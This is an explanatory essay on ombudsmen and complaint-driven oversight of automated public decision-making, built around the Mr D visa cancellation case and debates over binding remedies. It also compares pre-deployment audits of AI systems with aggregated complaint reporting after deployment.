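# Complaint-Driven Oversight Bodies as a Check on Deployed AI Systems

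## How ombudsmen and similar bodies investigate complaints

An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies and recommends remedies, usually without power to impose them. The word is Swedish for "agent" or "representative", and Sweden created the first national office in 1809. Finland followed in 1919, Denmark in 1955, and Norway and New Zealand in 1962, according to Anderson and Stockton's *Federal Ombudsmen*. The Swedish ombudsman could prosecute other officials. The post-war offices dropped this power, and ombudsmen have since relied mainly on published reports.

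Government agencies now leave many decisions about visas, benefits and care to computers. Lawyers call this automated decision-making, which means using a computer system to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person, whether the system follows fixed rules or a model learned from data. People who think the computer got it wrong often complain to an ombudsman, who can only make recommendations. People disagree about whether those recommendations change what agencies do, and whether complaints reveal failures missed by a pre-deployment audit, meaning any testing or assessment of a system before an agency uses it on the public.

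### Relatives of the ombudsman, and some contrasts

The ombudsman is one of several kinds of oversight body that investigate mainly in response to complaints. Equality bodies take complaints of discrimination, often against employers and shops as well as the state. Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal information, and many can fine or give orders. Some industry regulators also rely largely on customer reports. The boundaries between these bodies are not always clear, so statutes let them pass complaints to one another. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, which covers federal agencies, can transfer a privacy complaint to the Information Commissioner, a broadcasting complaint to the media regulator, and others to an industry's own ombudsman. Complaints about private firms can far outnumber those about government. SBS's *A troubling new record as Australians' financial woes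 surge* (2026) reported that Australians lodged a record 111,373 complaints with the country's financial complaints body in 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 11,834 that year in its core jurisdiction over federal agencies.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff look at how an agency reached its decision and recommend improvements. Unlike a court, whose rulings on the law bind the losing party, the Ombudsman "cannot overturn agency decisions", and it does not make a new decision in the agency's place. But complaining is free, requires no lawyer, and can address conduct that was lawful but unfair. The Ombudsman is not the complainant's advocate. AustLII's legal handbook *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making* describes the office as impartial and answerable to Parliament.

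An auditor chooses what to examine, usually a whole programme and its accounts, without waiting for a complaint. A licensing regulator can act earlier, by refusing permission before an activity begins, and can also withdraw permission later. An ombudsman mostly investigates after harm has occurred, but the inquiry can extend beyond the case of the person who complained. The American law professor Walter Gellhorn, whom Anderson and Stockton quote, described the classic Scandinavian ombudsman as looking into problems of which one person's complaint might be "merely a symptom of a general condition".

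### The case of Mr D

In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson described the experience of a man he called Mr D, a foreign citizen who lives in Australia with his wife and two children. Mr D applied for a protection visa, which Australia grants to refugees, and the Department of Home Affairs refused it. He appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which at the time reviewed federal decisions. The tribunal split the family's case between two of its divisions and turned down his request to hear the parts together.

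The General Division set aside the refusal of Mr D's application and sent the application back to the department for reconsideration. Three months later the Migration and Refugee Division sent back his wife's application too, but said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the General Division had already dealt with it. The department's record of the second ruling included the statement about jurisdiction but left out the reason.

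In October 2023 that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of Mr D's Bridging Visa A, a temporary visa for people waiting on an application. The system had applied a clause of the Migration Regulations for people who have not sought review as the law requires. Mr D had sought review properly and won, so the cancellation was unlawful.

The failure began as an ordinary data error and became serious because of how staff responded. Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa, and the department told him to apply again. It then rejected his application as invalid, saying he had no undecided application for a longer-term visa, which was wrong in fact and in law. It rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. That reason was true, but Anderson found the rejection unreasonable because the department already held everything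 it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful and had not checked. Meanwhile, Mr D's employer had suspended him, and the family went more than two months without income. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop complaining about the matter. His third application succeeded.

### From complaint to report

Australia's *Ombudsman Act 1976* is a convenient model because it sets out nearly every step an ombudsman takes. The section numbers below come from the version on the Federal Register of Legislation in force from 15 February 2025. The Register also lists a newer version from 17 October 2026, in which the sections on reports have the same headings.

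The complainant goes to the agency first. Under section 6, the Ombudsman may decline to investigate until the person has complained to the agency and received no redress or inadequate redress. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *How to make a complaint* is firmer, stating that the office will not accept a complaint that skips this step. The rule keeps many problems that an agency can fix in a day from reaching the office. It also means that someone in Mr D's position must first argue with the people who are refusing to look into the matter.

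Staff then decide whether the complaint is admissible. It must concern "a matter of administration", which excludes the acts of ministers and judges, most public-service employment disputes, and the intelligence agencies. Mr D could complain about what the department did with the tribunal's ruling, but not about the ruling itself. The Ombudsman may also turn away a complaint that is frivolous, that was made more than 12 months after the person learned of the problem, or that does not warrant investigation "having regard to all the circumstances". If the complainant has taken the matter to a court or tribunal, the Ombudsman needs special reasons to proceed.

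The phrase about circumstances gives staff wide discretion, and they need it. The office received 26,038 complaints across all its functions in 2025, and its *Portfolio Budget Statements 2026-27* (2026) provide for an average of 330 staff. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Statement* (2026), Anderson wrote that his officers assess every complaint but do not formally investigate them all. They ask, among other things, whether the issue is substantial, what the office could achieve, and whether it has considered the issue before. The proportion fully investigated can be small. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) closed 6,075 complaints, of which 163 had reached full investigation, according to its *2025-26 Complaints statistics*. It upheld 81% of those 163 wholly or in part, but staff had already selected them as worth pursuing, so the figure does not show how often complainants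 in general are right.

Section 5 allows the Ombudsman to open an own-initiative investigation, which doesn't require a complaint. According to Anderson's statement, this is the office's most common way of tackling a problem that affects many people. The Ombudsman chooses subjects based partly on trends in complaints, including those that staff closed without investigating, and partly on news reports and agencies' admissions of mistakes.

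The Ombudsman must tell the head of the agency before starting an investigation, and then investigates in private. The Ombudsman can require a person, by written notice, to produce documents or attend to answer questions (section 9), under oath if necessary (section 13), and the office's staff can enter government premises (section 14). Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse risks three months in prison or a fine, and the Ombudsman can ask the Federal Court to order compliance. Officials cannot withhold a document on the grounds that it contains legal advice, but the Attorney-General can block access by certifying that disclosure would, for instance, reveal Cabinet deliberations.

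Parliament strengthened these powers in February 2025, after a Royal Commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Agency heads and their staff must now use their "best endeavours" to assist. Investigators can also read an agency's electronic records remotely, which might mean using a user account and password or an agency-supplied laptop, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. Investigators who can read the records themselves depend less on the agency's summary, which was the problem in Mr D's case.

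Investigators seldom need their formal powers, and the great majority of complaints end without a formal recommendation, according to AustLII. In Mr D's case, Home Affairs told the Ombudsman how the record entry had triggered the cancellation, something it had never explained to him.

Before criticising an agency in a report, the Ombudsman must give its head and the officer chiefly responsible a chance to appear and make submissions (section 8(5)). Ombudsmen commonly do this by sending a draft and inviting a reply. If a minister asks for a consultation, the Ombudsman must also hold one before forming a final opinion. An agency can use this stage to correct errors of fact or to bargain over wording, and because the exchange is private, outsiders rarely learn which happened.

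Under section 15, the Ombudsman may find that an action appears to have been contrary to law; was unreasonable, unjust, oppressive or improperly discriminatory; rested on a mistake of law or fact; or was "in all the circumstances, wrong". Many countries call such faults maladministration. Section 15 also covers actions that correctly follow an unjust rule, which matters for automated systems because they can apply such a rule without error. In Mr D's case, Anderson found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably.

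Under the same section, the Ombudsman can advise an agency to reconsider, cancel or vary a decision, to repair its effects, to give reasons, or to change the rule or practice behind it. He can ask the agency to say by a given date what it proposes to do, and he must send the report to the minister. The agency may comment, but section 15 does not require it to comply.

If the agency does not act adequately within a reasonable time, the Ombudsman may write to the Prime Minister (section 16). He may send a special report to both Houses of Parliament (section 17) only after doing so, and he must include any comments the agency made. This process ends in publicity and political pressure, and the Ombudsman never gains the legal authority to order a remedy. Under section 19, he can also report to Parliament on any matter arising from his work without first going to the Prime Minister.

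When ombudsmen follow up on a recommendation, they distinguish acceptance, which is the agency's statement that it agrees, from implementation, which is evidence that it did what it agreed to do. The Commonwealth Ombudsman publishes its checks in a series called *Actions Speak*, subtitled "Did they do what they said they would?" Agencies accept recommendations far more readily than they implement them, or at least acceptance is much easier to count.

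### Repairing one case and changing a practice

Anderson made six recommendations about Mr D, and Home Affairs agreed to all of them.

| What the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended | Who stands to benefit |
|---|---|
| 1. Apologise for the unlawful cancellation | Mr D |
| 2. Apologise for the two wrong refusals | Mr D |
| 3. Tell him how to claim compensation for the lost income | Mr D and his family |
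| 4. Deal quickly with any claim he makes | Mr D and his family |
| 5. Review how staff record tribunal and court outcomes | Anyone with a tribunal or court ruling |
| 6. Review why the correction took over two months, and whether the safeguards on automated decisions are sufficient | Anyone whose visa the system can cancel |

The first four are worthwhile individual remedies. The department had earlier told Mr D only that it had corrected his visa status and trusted that this resolved the matter. When asked about compensation, it said that he had not applied for any and that its website described the scheme. But the department could fully carry out all four and still cancel another person's visa in the same way.

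The last two recommendations could lead to practice change, a lasting change in how an agency treats everyone in the same position, but both call for a review, which may conclude that nothing needs to change. The department also said less in reply to these two. It agreed to recommendation 5 without further comment. In response to recommendation 6, it promised a review "into action taken in response to the error that occurred", which covers the delay but does not mention the safeguards. None of the six recommendations calls for the department to search its records for other people who lost a visa through a similar entry. Some ombudsmen's cases do lead agencies to help people other than the complainant. The state ombudsman for New South Wales obtained a $10,000 refund for a man after a system error had delayed an insurance claim over his mother's hospital costs, and the health district then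 took remedial action for others affected.

An audit before launch might well have passed the visa system, because a tester who gave it complete records would probably have seen it cancel the right visas. The failure required an unusual split ruling, a record that omitted the reason, and then staff who would not open the file. Those staff could at least have corrected the error, whereas assessors who use Australia's aged-care assessment tool cannot change its results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

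### Fixed rules and learned models

The software that cancelled Mr D's visa was rule-based. People had written its conditions in advance, and each corresponded to a provision of law. The Ombudsman could therefore trace the error by identifying the exact subclause of the regulations, the record entry that satisfied it, and the tribunal ruling that contradicted the entry.

A learned model, by contrast, scores new cases by their statistical resemblance to the large set of past cases it was trained on. If a department used such a model to rank visa applicants by risk, an investigator might not be able to tell from an applicant's file whether the score was a mistake, because there would be no written rule to check it against. The fault might show only across thousands of applicants, for example as higher scores for one nationality without good reason. To find it, an ombudsman would need the data,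 some statistical skill, and probably the model itself.

Most of the evidence on ombudsmen and automated decisions concerns rule-based systems, not learned models. Some of it should also apply to learned models, because bad data can cause errors in either kind of system and officials can defer to either kind without checking. Comparing an output with the legal rule it was supposed to apply works much less well for learned models. The Ombudsman used that comparison to establish that the cancellation in Mr D's case was unlawful.

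## The case for and against giving overseers binding powers

The Commonwealth Ombudsman could show that Home Affairs had cancelled Mr D's visa unlawfully, but could not order the department to compensate him. Binding power, the legal authority to order a remedy, would let it do so. Many ombudsmen do not want this power. They argue that agencies cooperate with an investigator who cannot punish them, and that orders would secure compliance in individual cases but make wider reform less likely. Critics reply that agencies cooperate only until a recommendation costs them a lot of money.

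### Why many ombudsmen prefer persuasion

In *Submission of Evidence on the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsperson Bill*, Brian Thompson, a law lecturer at Liverpool University, defended leaving an ombudsman's recommendations unenforceable. The bill would let complainants sue any public body within the ombudsman's remit for a remedy. Thompson attached a 2008 article, written with Richard Kirkham and Trevor Buck, that quotes two ombudsmen on binding powers. Ann Abraham, then the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, told MPs that "seeking to persuade" created a much better relationship than announcing a binding decision. Adam Peat, an ombudsman in Wales, said that compulsion would "frankly be overkill" and might jeopardise a generally cooperative relationship.

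Officials who expect a binding order have more reason than those who expect a recommendation to call in lawyers and disclose only what the law requires, rather than admit a mistake early and explain how it happened. This is a limited argument against binding powers, because many ombudsmen can already compel agencies to produce documents. Goodwill mainly adds information that an investigator would not know to demand, such as which of several thousand records matters, or that another office had the same trouble last year.

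It also makes quick settlements possible. Staff of the Dutch National Ombudsman often begin by putting the complainant in touch with the office concerned, and an explanation or apology may be enough. According to *The surplus value of the ombudsman* (ten Berge and Langbroek, 2005), 76% of the 2,137 inquiries recorded for 2004 ended without a report.

Ombudsmen can also deal with conduct that courts cannot. A Dutch administrative court hears challenges only to formal written decisions. The person suing must have a direct interest, have first objected to the authority itself, pay a fee and meet a six-week deadline. The ombudsman can examine almost any conduct. For example, police who found a car with a broken window would tow it to a safe place and leave the owner to pay about €200. A court in Amsterdam ruled this lawful. The ombudsman still found the police careless, because they could easily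 have traced the owner and asked for the owner's preference.

To measure what ombudsmen achieve beyond single cases, the political scientist Larry Hill (1982), in *Reform, Justice and the Ombudsman*, reserved the word "impact" for policy changes with "consequences reaching into the future beyond the particular decision complained against". He called an impact a reform if its effects were good. Impact in this sense is close to practice change, although an agency can change a policy on paper while its staff carry on as before.

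Hill read the case notes published by Hawaii's ombudsman, Herman Doi, and counted 188 reforms in the office's first eight years, or about 24 a year. Doi searched his complete files for the same period and found 202. The average in New Zealand, which Hill had studied earlier, was 15 a year. Some of the American reforms went beyond what the law required. Iowa's ombudsman found that no due-process rule limited prison managers' discretion to move inmates to stricter conditions, but the managers agreed to start telling inmates why they were being moved. In Jackson County, Missouri, an inquiry into strip searches of people picked up for minor offences led to a county law and then a state law, though the ombudsman had no jurisdiction over the state.

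Hill counted the reforms but not the proposals that agencies turned down, so these counts don't show how often ombudsmen failed. He acknowledged having no definitive basis for judging whether 24 a year was a lot. Most of his examples also look cheap. An agency can usually give reasons for its decisions, publish a notice or drop a four-dollar handling fee without asking for a larger budget.

Withholding binding powers may also improve investigations. An ombudsman who cannot give orders has to convince people, which Thompson and his co-authors suggest leads ombudsmen to test their findings thoroughly. In Britain, a committee of MPs may then test them again. When ministers rejected Abraham's report on workplace pensions, the committee held three evidence sessions, questioned both her and the minister, and sided with Abraham.

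### Cooperative and coercive control

Persuasion may change an agency more than orders do. Hertogh (2001), in *Coercion, Cooperation and Control*, compared how Dutch administrative courts and the National Ombudsman affected agencies' policies. He distinguished coercive control, in which the overseer issues rulings that the agency must obey, from cooperative control, in which the overseer tries to win the agency's agreement to a solution through discussion. His results tentatively favoured the ombudsman, whose reports were more likely than court judgments to lead to long-term improvements in administration. He used a model of administrative decision-making to explain the difference.

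An ombudsman's recommendations can change an agency's policy more than a court's binding rulings do. A court that annuls a decision usually settles only whether the agency acted lawfully towards one person, so the agency can comply by making the same decision again with better reasons and leaving its general policy alone. An ombudsman can examine the policy itself, and officials who helped work out a change have less reason to evade it.

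But the comparison cannot show that the cooperative style caused the difference. Dutch law keeps the ombudsman out of most disputes that an administrative court could decide, so the courts get contested decisions about benefits, permits and immigration, while the ombudsman gets many complaints about delay, poor information and rudeness. Agencies may find it easier to answer letters faster than to change who qualifies for a benefit.

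The ombudsman's reports also seem to have been a poor guide to future conduct. Ten Berge and Langbroek took part in a Utrecht University review of his reports from 2001 and 2002. In them, he described the facts in great detail and judged the conduct proper or improper, but hardly ever stated a rule that an agency could apply to the next case. The reviewers had to extract about 200 such rules themselves. If the reports did change policy, much of that change may have come from conversations around them.

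### Why sceptics want orders

South Africa's Chief Justice, Mogoeng (2016), put the sceptics' case bluntly in *EFF v Speaker of the National Assembly*. The country's ombudsman, the Public Protector, investigates corruption and poor administration, including by the President. Mogoeng reasoned that people under investigation will probably resist findings that damage their reputations, and that if compliance were optional, "very few culprits, if any at all, would allow it to have any effect". He also doubted that it made sense to pay for offices and staff across the country if the people they investigated could ignore the results.

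This is too strong as a general prediction, since agencies in many countries accept most recommendations. Sceptics have a better case if they claim only that agencies accept inexpensive recommendations and resist those that cost money or embarrass a minister. Kirkham and Sthumcke (2020), in *The common law theory and practice of the Ombudsman/judiciary relationship*, attribute an ombudsman's effective power to "executive acquiescence", meaning that government goes along with it. On the sceptics' view, a government can stop going along whenever complying would be too expensive or embarrassing.

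Politics may also affect implementation more than the quality of the investigation does. Van Acker and Bouckaert (2019), in *The impact of supreme audit institutions and ombudsmen*, examined 14 cases in Belgium and the Netherlands and found that coalition agreements and politicians' efforts to save face explained implementation better than how auditors or ombudsmen had done their work. This is weak evidence against the claim that authority comes from good investigation, because only four cases involved ombudsmen, all of them Belgian.

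More worryingly, an overseer who depends on goodwill may soften a finding before anyone sees it, as critics say happened in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt. An investigator who expects a refusal can recommend a review instead of a repayment, or call a practice unclear when it looks unlawful. Hill knew of American ombudsmen who left reforms they had achieved out of their reports, because they feared that embarrassed agencies would stop cooperating. He thought this was a mistake even as a way to keep cooperation, because agencies would come to respect a firm ombudsman more, and quiet ones risked accusations of collusion. Because these ombudsmen were keeping quiet about successes, the example shows that the motive exists but not that ombudsmen weaken their findings.

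British governments have sometimes paid compensation when nobody could make them, which weakens the sceptics' case, although it may take a long time and a Parliament willing to press the matter. In the 1960s the Foreign Office refused to compensate a group of former prisoners held at Sachsenhausen, a German concentration camp. After the Parliamentary Ombudsman reported and MPs applied pressure, the Foreign Secretary agreed to pay, but he still refused to accept all of the criticism. Later governments disputed findings about the failed investment firm Barlow Clowes and about homes blighted by the Channel Tunnel rail link. Thompson and his co-authors recount that these governments carried out the recommendations anyway, "out of respect" for the office.

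### A duty to give good reasons

The pensions dispute mentioned above led English judges to adopt a middle course between letting the government freely reject an overseer's findings and making them binding. By the government's estimate, as many as 125,000 people lost significant parts of their workplace pensions between 1997 and 2004, when many schemes closed without enough money. Abraham found that official leaflets had been potentially misleading about how safe the pensions were, and that the Department for Work and Pensions had changed a rule on the schemes' minimum funding without properly weighing the relevant considerations. The department rejected both findings, replying that the leaflets were only introductory, that it had followed its actuaries' advice, that the schemes' trustees were responsible for the losses, and that the remedy would be unrealistically expensive.

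Four scheme members sued in *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*. The first judge held that a minister had to accept an ombudsman's findings unless they were objectively flawed, irrational or peripheral, or unless new evidence had appeared. In 2008 the Court of Appeal substituted a weaker rule. A minister may reject a finding of maladministration but must have "cogent reasons", and simply holding a different reasonable view is not enough.

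The leaflets show the distinction most clearly. Reasonable people might disagree about whether a leaflet misleads its readers, so a minister who says only that he has read it and finds it clear has a rational opinion. But that opinion is not a reason to set aside the result of an investigation that Parliament created the ombudsman to carry out. He would have a reason if he could show that the ombudsman's reasoning fails on a particular point.

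The department passed this test on the funding rule because it had directly answered the criticism. It failed on the leaflets because it had offered its own analysis without addressing Abraham's. The court thought the department could rationally deny having directly caused the financial losses. But the department had ignored people's outrage and their lost chances to protect themselves, so it could not reject her finding of injustice outright.

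The Court of Appeal required the department to reconsider but did not order it to pay anyone. Ministers had already announced a larger assistance scheme in December 2007, and Abraham accepted it as full compliance with her main recommendation. Thompson and his co-authors think it highly probable that the litigation helped bring about the scheme.

The *Bradley* rule lets complainants challenge evasive replies while leaving public spending decisions to ministers. Its weakness is that it covers only findings, not recommendations, so a government can admit the fault and still refuse compensation. This is roughly what happened in a later dispute about the state pension. The ombudsman's office found that the same department had been too slow to write to women about increases in their state pension age, and recommended compensation. The government refused in December 2024, and the campaign group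 WASPI (Women Against State Pension Inequality) sought judicial review. According to the group, the case brought to light important research that the department had commissioned, and ministers agreed to reconsider.

Ministers reached the same answer in January 2026. They acknowledged and apologised for a 28-month delay but would not pay compensation, as Pensions Age's *Government rejects WASPI compensation again after revisiting original decision* reported. They argued that most of the women already knew about the change. A flat-rate payment would cost an estimated £10.5 billion and go to many women who already knew, according to Which?'s *Waspi ruling*. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* suggested that officials had wanted technical grounds for refusing because ministers did not want to admit that compensation was too expensive. This is an inference about motive, but governments that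 must give reasons are tempted to argue about evidence when their real objection is the cost.

The two sides were still in litigation in October 2026. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Women against State Pension Inequality* (2026), the department estimated its legal costs at about £120,000 plus VAT. That is almost nothing compared with £10.5 billion, so legal costs give ministers little reason to settle. The campaign acknowledged, in a statement quoted in MoneyWeek's *Waspi women compensation rejected again by the government*, that a court could reject the government's reasons and require a fresh decision but could not order the government to pay compensation.

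### Orders that stand until a court removes them

South Africa's Constitutional Court went further. The Public Protector had found that the state paid for improvements unrelated to security at President Jacob Zuma's private home, including a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and an amphitheatre. She directed him to establish their reasonable cost with help from the police and the Treasury, repay a reasonable share of it, and reprimand the ministers responsible. He instead relied on a report in which his Minister of Police concluded that these were security features and that he owed nothing. The National Assembly passed a resolution to the same effect.

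Mogoeng held that the directions were binding. The President could doubt them and commission another inquiry, but only a court could release him from them, and he had never asked one to. In an earlier case, a lower court had held that officials could reject the Public Protector's findings as long as the rejection was not irrational, which is close to the English rule. Mogoeng objected that that test seemed to let the person under investigation judge whether the rejection was rational.

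Only some of the Public Protector's proposals are binding. She may mediate, give advice or make an ordinary recommendation, and the legal effect of her decision depends on its nature, context and wording. This leaves room for persuasion in ordinary cases, but it can also lead an agency and a complainant to disagree about whether a particular measure is binding.

The main practical difference between these designs is who has to start a lawsuit when an agency disagrees.

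| Design | Example | What a dissatisfied agency can do | Who must go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Refuse and put up with the publicity | Nobody |
| Cogent reasons | UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | Answer the finding, or accept it and refuse the remedy | The complainant, to challenge the reasons |
| Binding unless a court sets it aside | South Africa's Public Protector, for some remedies | Comply or challenge the order | The agency |
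| Court enforcement | Northern Ireland's former Commissioner for Complaints | Contest the claim in a county court | The complainant, to obtain damages |

Under the South African rule, an agency that does nothing is breaking the law, which matters most to complainants who cannot afford to sue. But somebody may still have to enforce the order. The President neither paid nor reprimanded anyone until two opposition parties took the matter to court. The Northern Irish arrangement left enforcement to the complainant, and when Thompson wrote, nobody had used it since 1985. He reported that most of the earlier cases had concerned public-sector jobs, which few other ombudsmen deal with. The long disuse could mean that the threat of enforcement worked, or that it was irrelevant.

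Binding power would also change how ombudsmen work. Lawyers already complain that ombudsmen make findings without cross-examination or an independent appeal. Thompson and his co-authors answer that agencies can comment on the allegations and the draft report, and can ask a court to review the result. They also argue that an appeal is unnecessary because most ombudsmen's reports do not determine anyone's legal rights. That argument would not apply to an ombudsman who could order payment. Parliament might have to add hearings and appeals, which would make complaining slower and more expensive, and agencies would have more reason to send lawyers from the start.

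Binding powers need not cause serious problems. The same article points out that some private-sector ombudsmen, including Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, make binding decisions, and no major drawbacks have come to light. But ordering a bank to compensate a customer is a smaller step than ordering a government to spend billions or rewrite a benefit rule. Many people would want elected politicians to make decisions about public spending and benefit rules.

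### Evidence that would separate the two views

Kirkham has questioned whether ombudsmen or academics have fully demonstrated the gains in accountability, trust and justice that ombudsmen claim. Average acceptance rates are little help, because both supporters and opponents of binding powers expect them to be high. Suppose an ombudsman makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are for apologies, reviews and small payments and ten are for large repayments. If agencies accept the 90 and refuse the ten, the acceptance rate is 90%. If the ombudsman foresees the refusals and drops the ten, the rate rises to 100%, but the people owed large repayments are no better off.

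A better test would track the recommendations that are expensive or embarrassing for agencies to carry out. Researchers would estimate the expense and embarrassment of each one before the agency replied, then record whether the agency complied in full, how long it took, and whether it acted before or after pressure from Parliament or a court. If agencies usually carried out these recommendations after persuasion alone, the case for binding powers would be weak. To detect whether investigators had softened their recommendations, researchers would also need the early drafts, which ombudsmen generally keep private. So far, Britain's two pension disputes support opposite conclusions, and one of them is unfinished.

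For an automated system, the costly recommendation would often be to find and compensate everyone affected by an error, or to switch the system off until the agency fixed it.

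## The case for testing before deployment and the case for listening to complaints

The most obvious reason to audit software before using it on the public is that an agency that catches an error before launch doesn't have to find and compensate the people it would have harmed, or switch off a system its staff have come to rely on. But the system that cancelled Mr D's visa would probably have passed an audit, and only a complaint exposed the fault. Political scientists discussed a similar choice, between inspecting agencies and waiting for someone to object, decades before anyone applied it to AI.

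### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of their actions on its own initiative, to find violations of its goals and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse agencies of violations and seek remedies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) uses annual budget hearings as its example of a patrol, and Congress's 2014 response to news that veterans had died while waiting for medical care as its example of an alarm. Some of that news came from journalists and some from the veterans department's inspector general, whose job is to inspect, so the two methods can overlap.

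McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer responding to complaints, or "fire alarms," to inspecting agencies routinely. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, this lets legislators look only at matters their constituents care about, take credit for fixing them, and leave interest groups to pay for the monitoring. A Congress that rarely inspects agencies is therefore not necessarily neglecting its duty.

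This explains legislators' behavior well, but it doesn't establish that alarms protect the public better. The monitoring work that Congress avoids falls to whoever has to notice the problem, document it and complain. A trade association can do that more easily than a family that has lost its income. A lack of complaints is also harder to interpret than a clean inspection. If inspectors check a random sample of decisions and find no violations, violations are probably rare. A lack of complaints may mean that nothing is wrong, or that the people affected have no way to tell. Even Mr D, who knew that he had lost his visa, could not see the record entry that led to the loss.

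Ombudsmen mostly respond to complaints, although they can also open investigations on their own initiative. A pre-deployment audit doesn't wait for a complaint either, but it is an unusual form of proactive oversight because it happens before there is any conduct to sample. Inspectors can also examine a system that is already in use, an option that a debate about audits versus complaints can easily overlook.

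### What auditors can find

A complaint comes only after at least one person has been harmed, and the harm may continue until somebody resolves the complaint. Money can at least partly make up for lost income like Mr D's, but not for a stroke or a death. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that governments should not wait to observe harms before acting, because powerful AI could cause severe and irreversible harm. It calls for policymakers to use simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, as well as evidence of past damage. It adds that early design choices are hard to undo.

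Auditors can also check how a system performs on people who would never complain. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, and many of those patients probably didn't know that software was scoring them every 15 minutes. The software was already in use, but a hospital could run much the same test before launch on its old records.

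The best argument for audits may be that they can reveal unequal treatment that no individual could see. Suppose a bank's software refuses 12% of the applicants in one group and 18% of those in another group whose finances are just as good. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the second group receives 60 extra refusals. None of the 180 people refused in that group can tell whether she is one of the 60, but an auditor with the data for both groups can calculate the gap. New York City requires audits of roughly this kind for some hiring software. Wong and colleagues broke down their results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's performance in a group depended closely on how common sepsis was in that group.

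Developers often test their own systems, which creates a conflict of interest. Bommasani and colleagues favour outside evaluators because there are thousands of potential ones, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial stake in the result. This is close to an argument for complaints, because if a wider range of testers will notice more, the whole affected public should notice more still.

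### What people who use a system can find

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone affected by a particular AI system should be able to report a bad experience with it. An administrator would pool the reports over time and act when they formed a pattern that met some condition. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government body or charity. Existing databases of AI incidents don't qualify, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems and so reveal little about how any one of them behaves. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition.

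Their first claim is that individual reports uncover "unknown unknowns", meaning faults that nobody thought to test for. Their example is an AI scribe, which writes up doctors' appointments. Clinicians who correct its notes might reveal that it tends to make mistakes when a patient must take medicine on a schedule. A tester could easily give the scribe a high average score without looking at those appointments separately. The clinician can spot the mistake without a theory about where the scribe will fail, because she knows what the patient's instructions should have been.

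Second, they claim that reports lead to wider changes only if somebody aggregates them. One bad experience does not prove that a system is faulty. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of reports to the US vaccine safety system helped establish that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that analysts would have learned this sooner if they had broken down the reports by demographic group from the start, and some of them have developed a statistical test for doing so. If they are right, reports as well as audits can be used to detect differences between groups. But health authorities know roughly how many young men they have vaccinated, while few agencies publish how many decisions their software makes about each group. Without that number, reports are much harder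 to interpret.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond, so many people get an answer. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same database. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that none exists, since regulators don't always disclose what prompted a case. Still, an office could resolve thousands of complaints one at a time without addressing the practice behind them.

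Bommasani and colleagues also support collecting reports of harm, which they call adverse event reporting. They point out that regulators can use reports to learn about harms they didn't list in advance, and that waiting for reports costs less than monitoring every system. They do not consider reports a substitute for large studies or randomised trials.

Both groups of researchers acknowledge that reports are poor data. People may not know that they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much trouble. Others may flood the system with false reports, as happens when crowds post hostile reviews of a product they dislike. Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee reports, as Bommasani and colleagues show by citing evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

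### When a harm becomes detectable

Knowing when a fault first leaves evidence makes much of the disagreement easier to settle. An auditor can find a fault before deployment if it is already in the test data, but nobody can find one that depends on a law that has not yet been passed.

| When the harm becomes detectable | What an audit before launch would show | What complaints would show |
|---|---|---|
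| It is already present in the test data | The size of the problem, if the auditor measures it | Separate bad results, with no pattern until someone pools them |
| Real inputs or records enter the system | Little, if the auditor used clean records | The entry that caused the error, once an investigator opens the file |
| The law, the data or the model changes | Nothing about the changed system | A rise in complaints after a particular date |
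| Staff lose the discretion to correct results | That the software works as designed | People with unusual circumstances whom staff could not help |
| Users behave in ways that nobody planned for | Results for the uses that testers thought of | What people are really doing with the system |

Waiting for complaints is hard to excuse when a fault is present in the test data, as with the bank's unequal refusals. The people refused are also badly placed to complain about the inequality.

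Mr D's case belongs with real inputs and record-keeping, and even an audit that used real records could have missed it. If such a combination of events occurs once in 50,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has only about a 2% chance of including one. A system that handles 500,000 cases a year would expose about ten people to the fault, and the Ombudsman needs only one of them to complain. Complaints have their clearest advantage with rare faults like this, because the public in effect tests every case.

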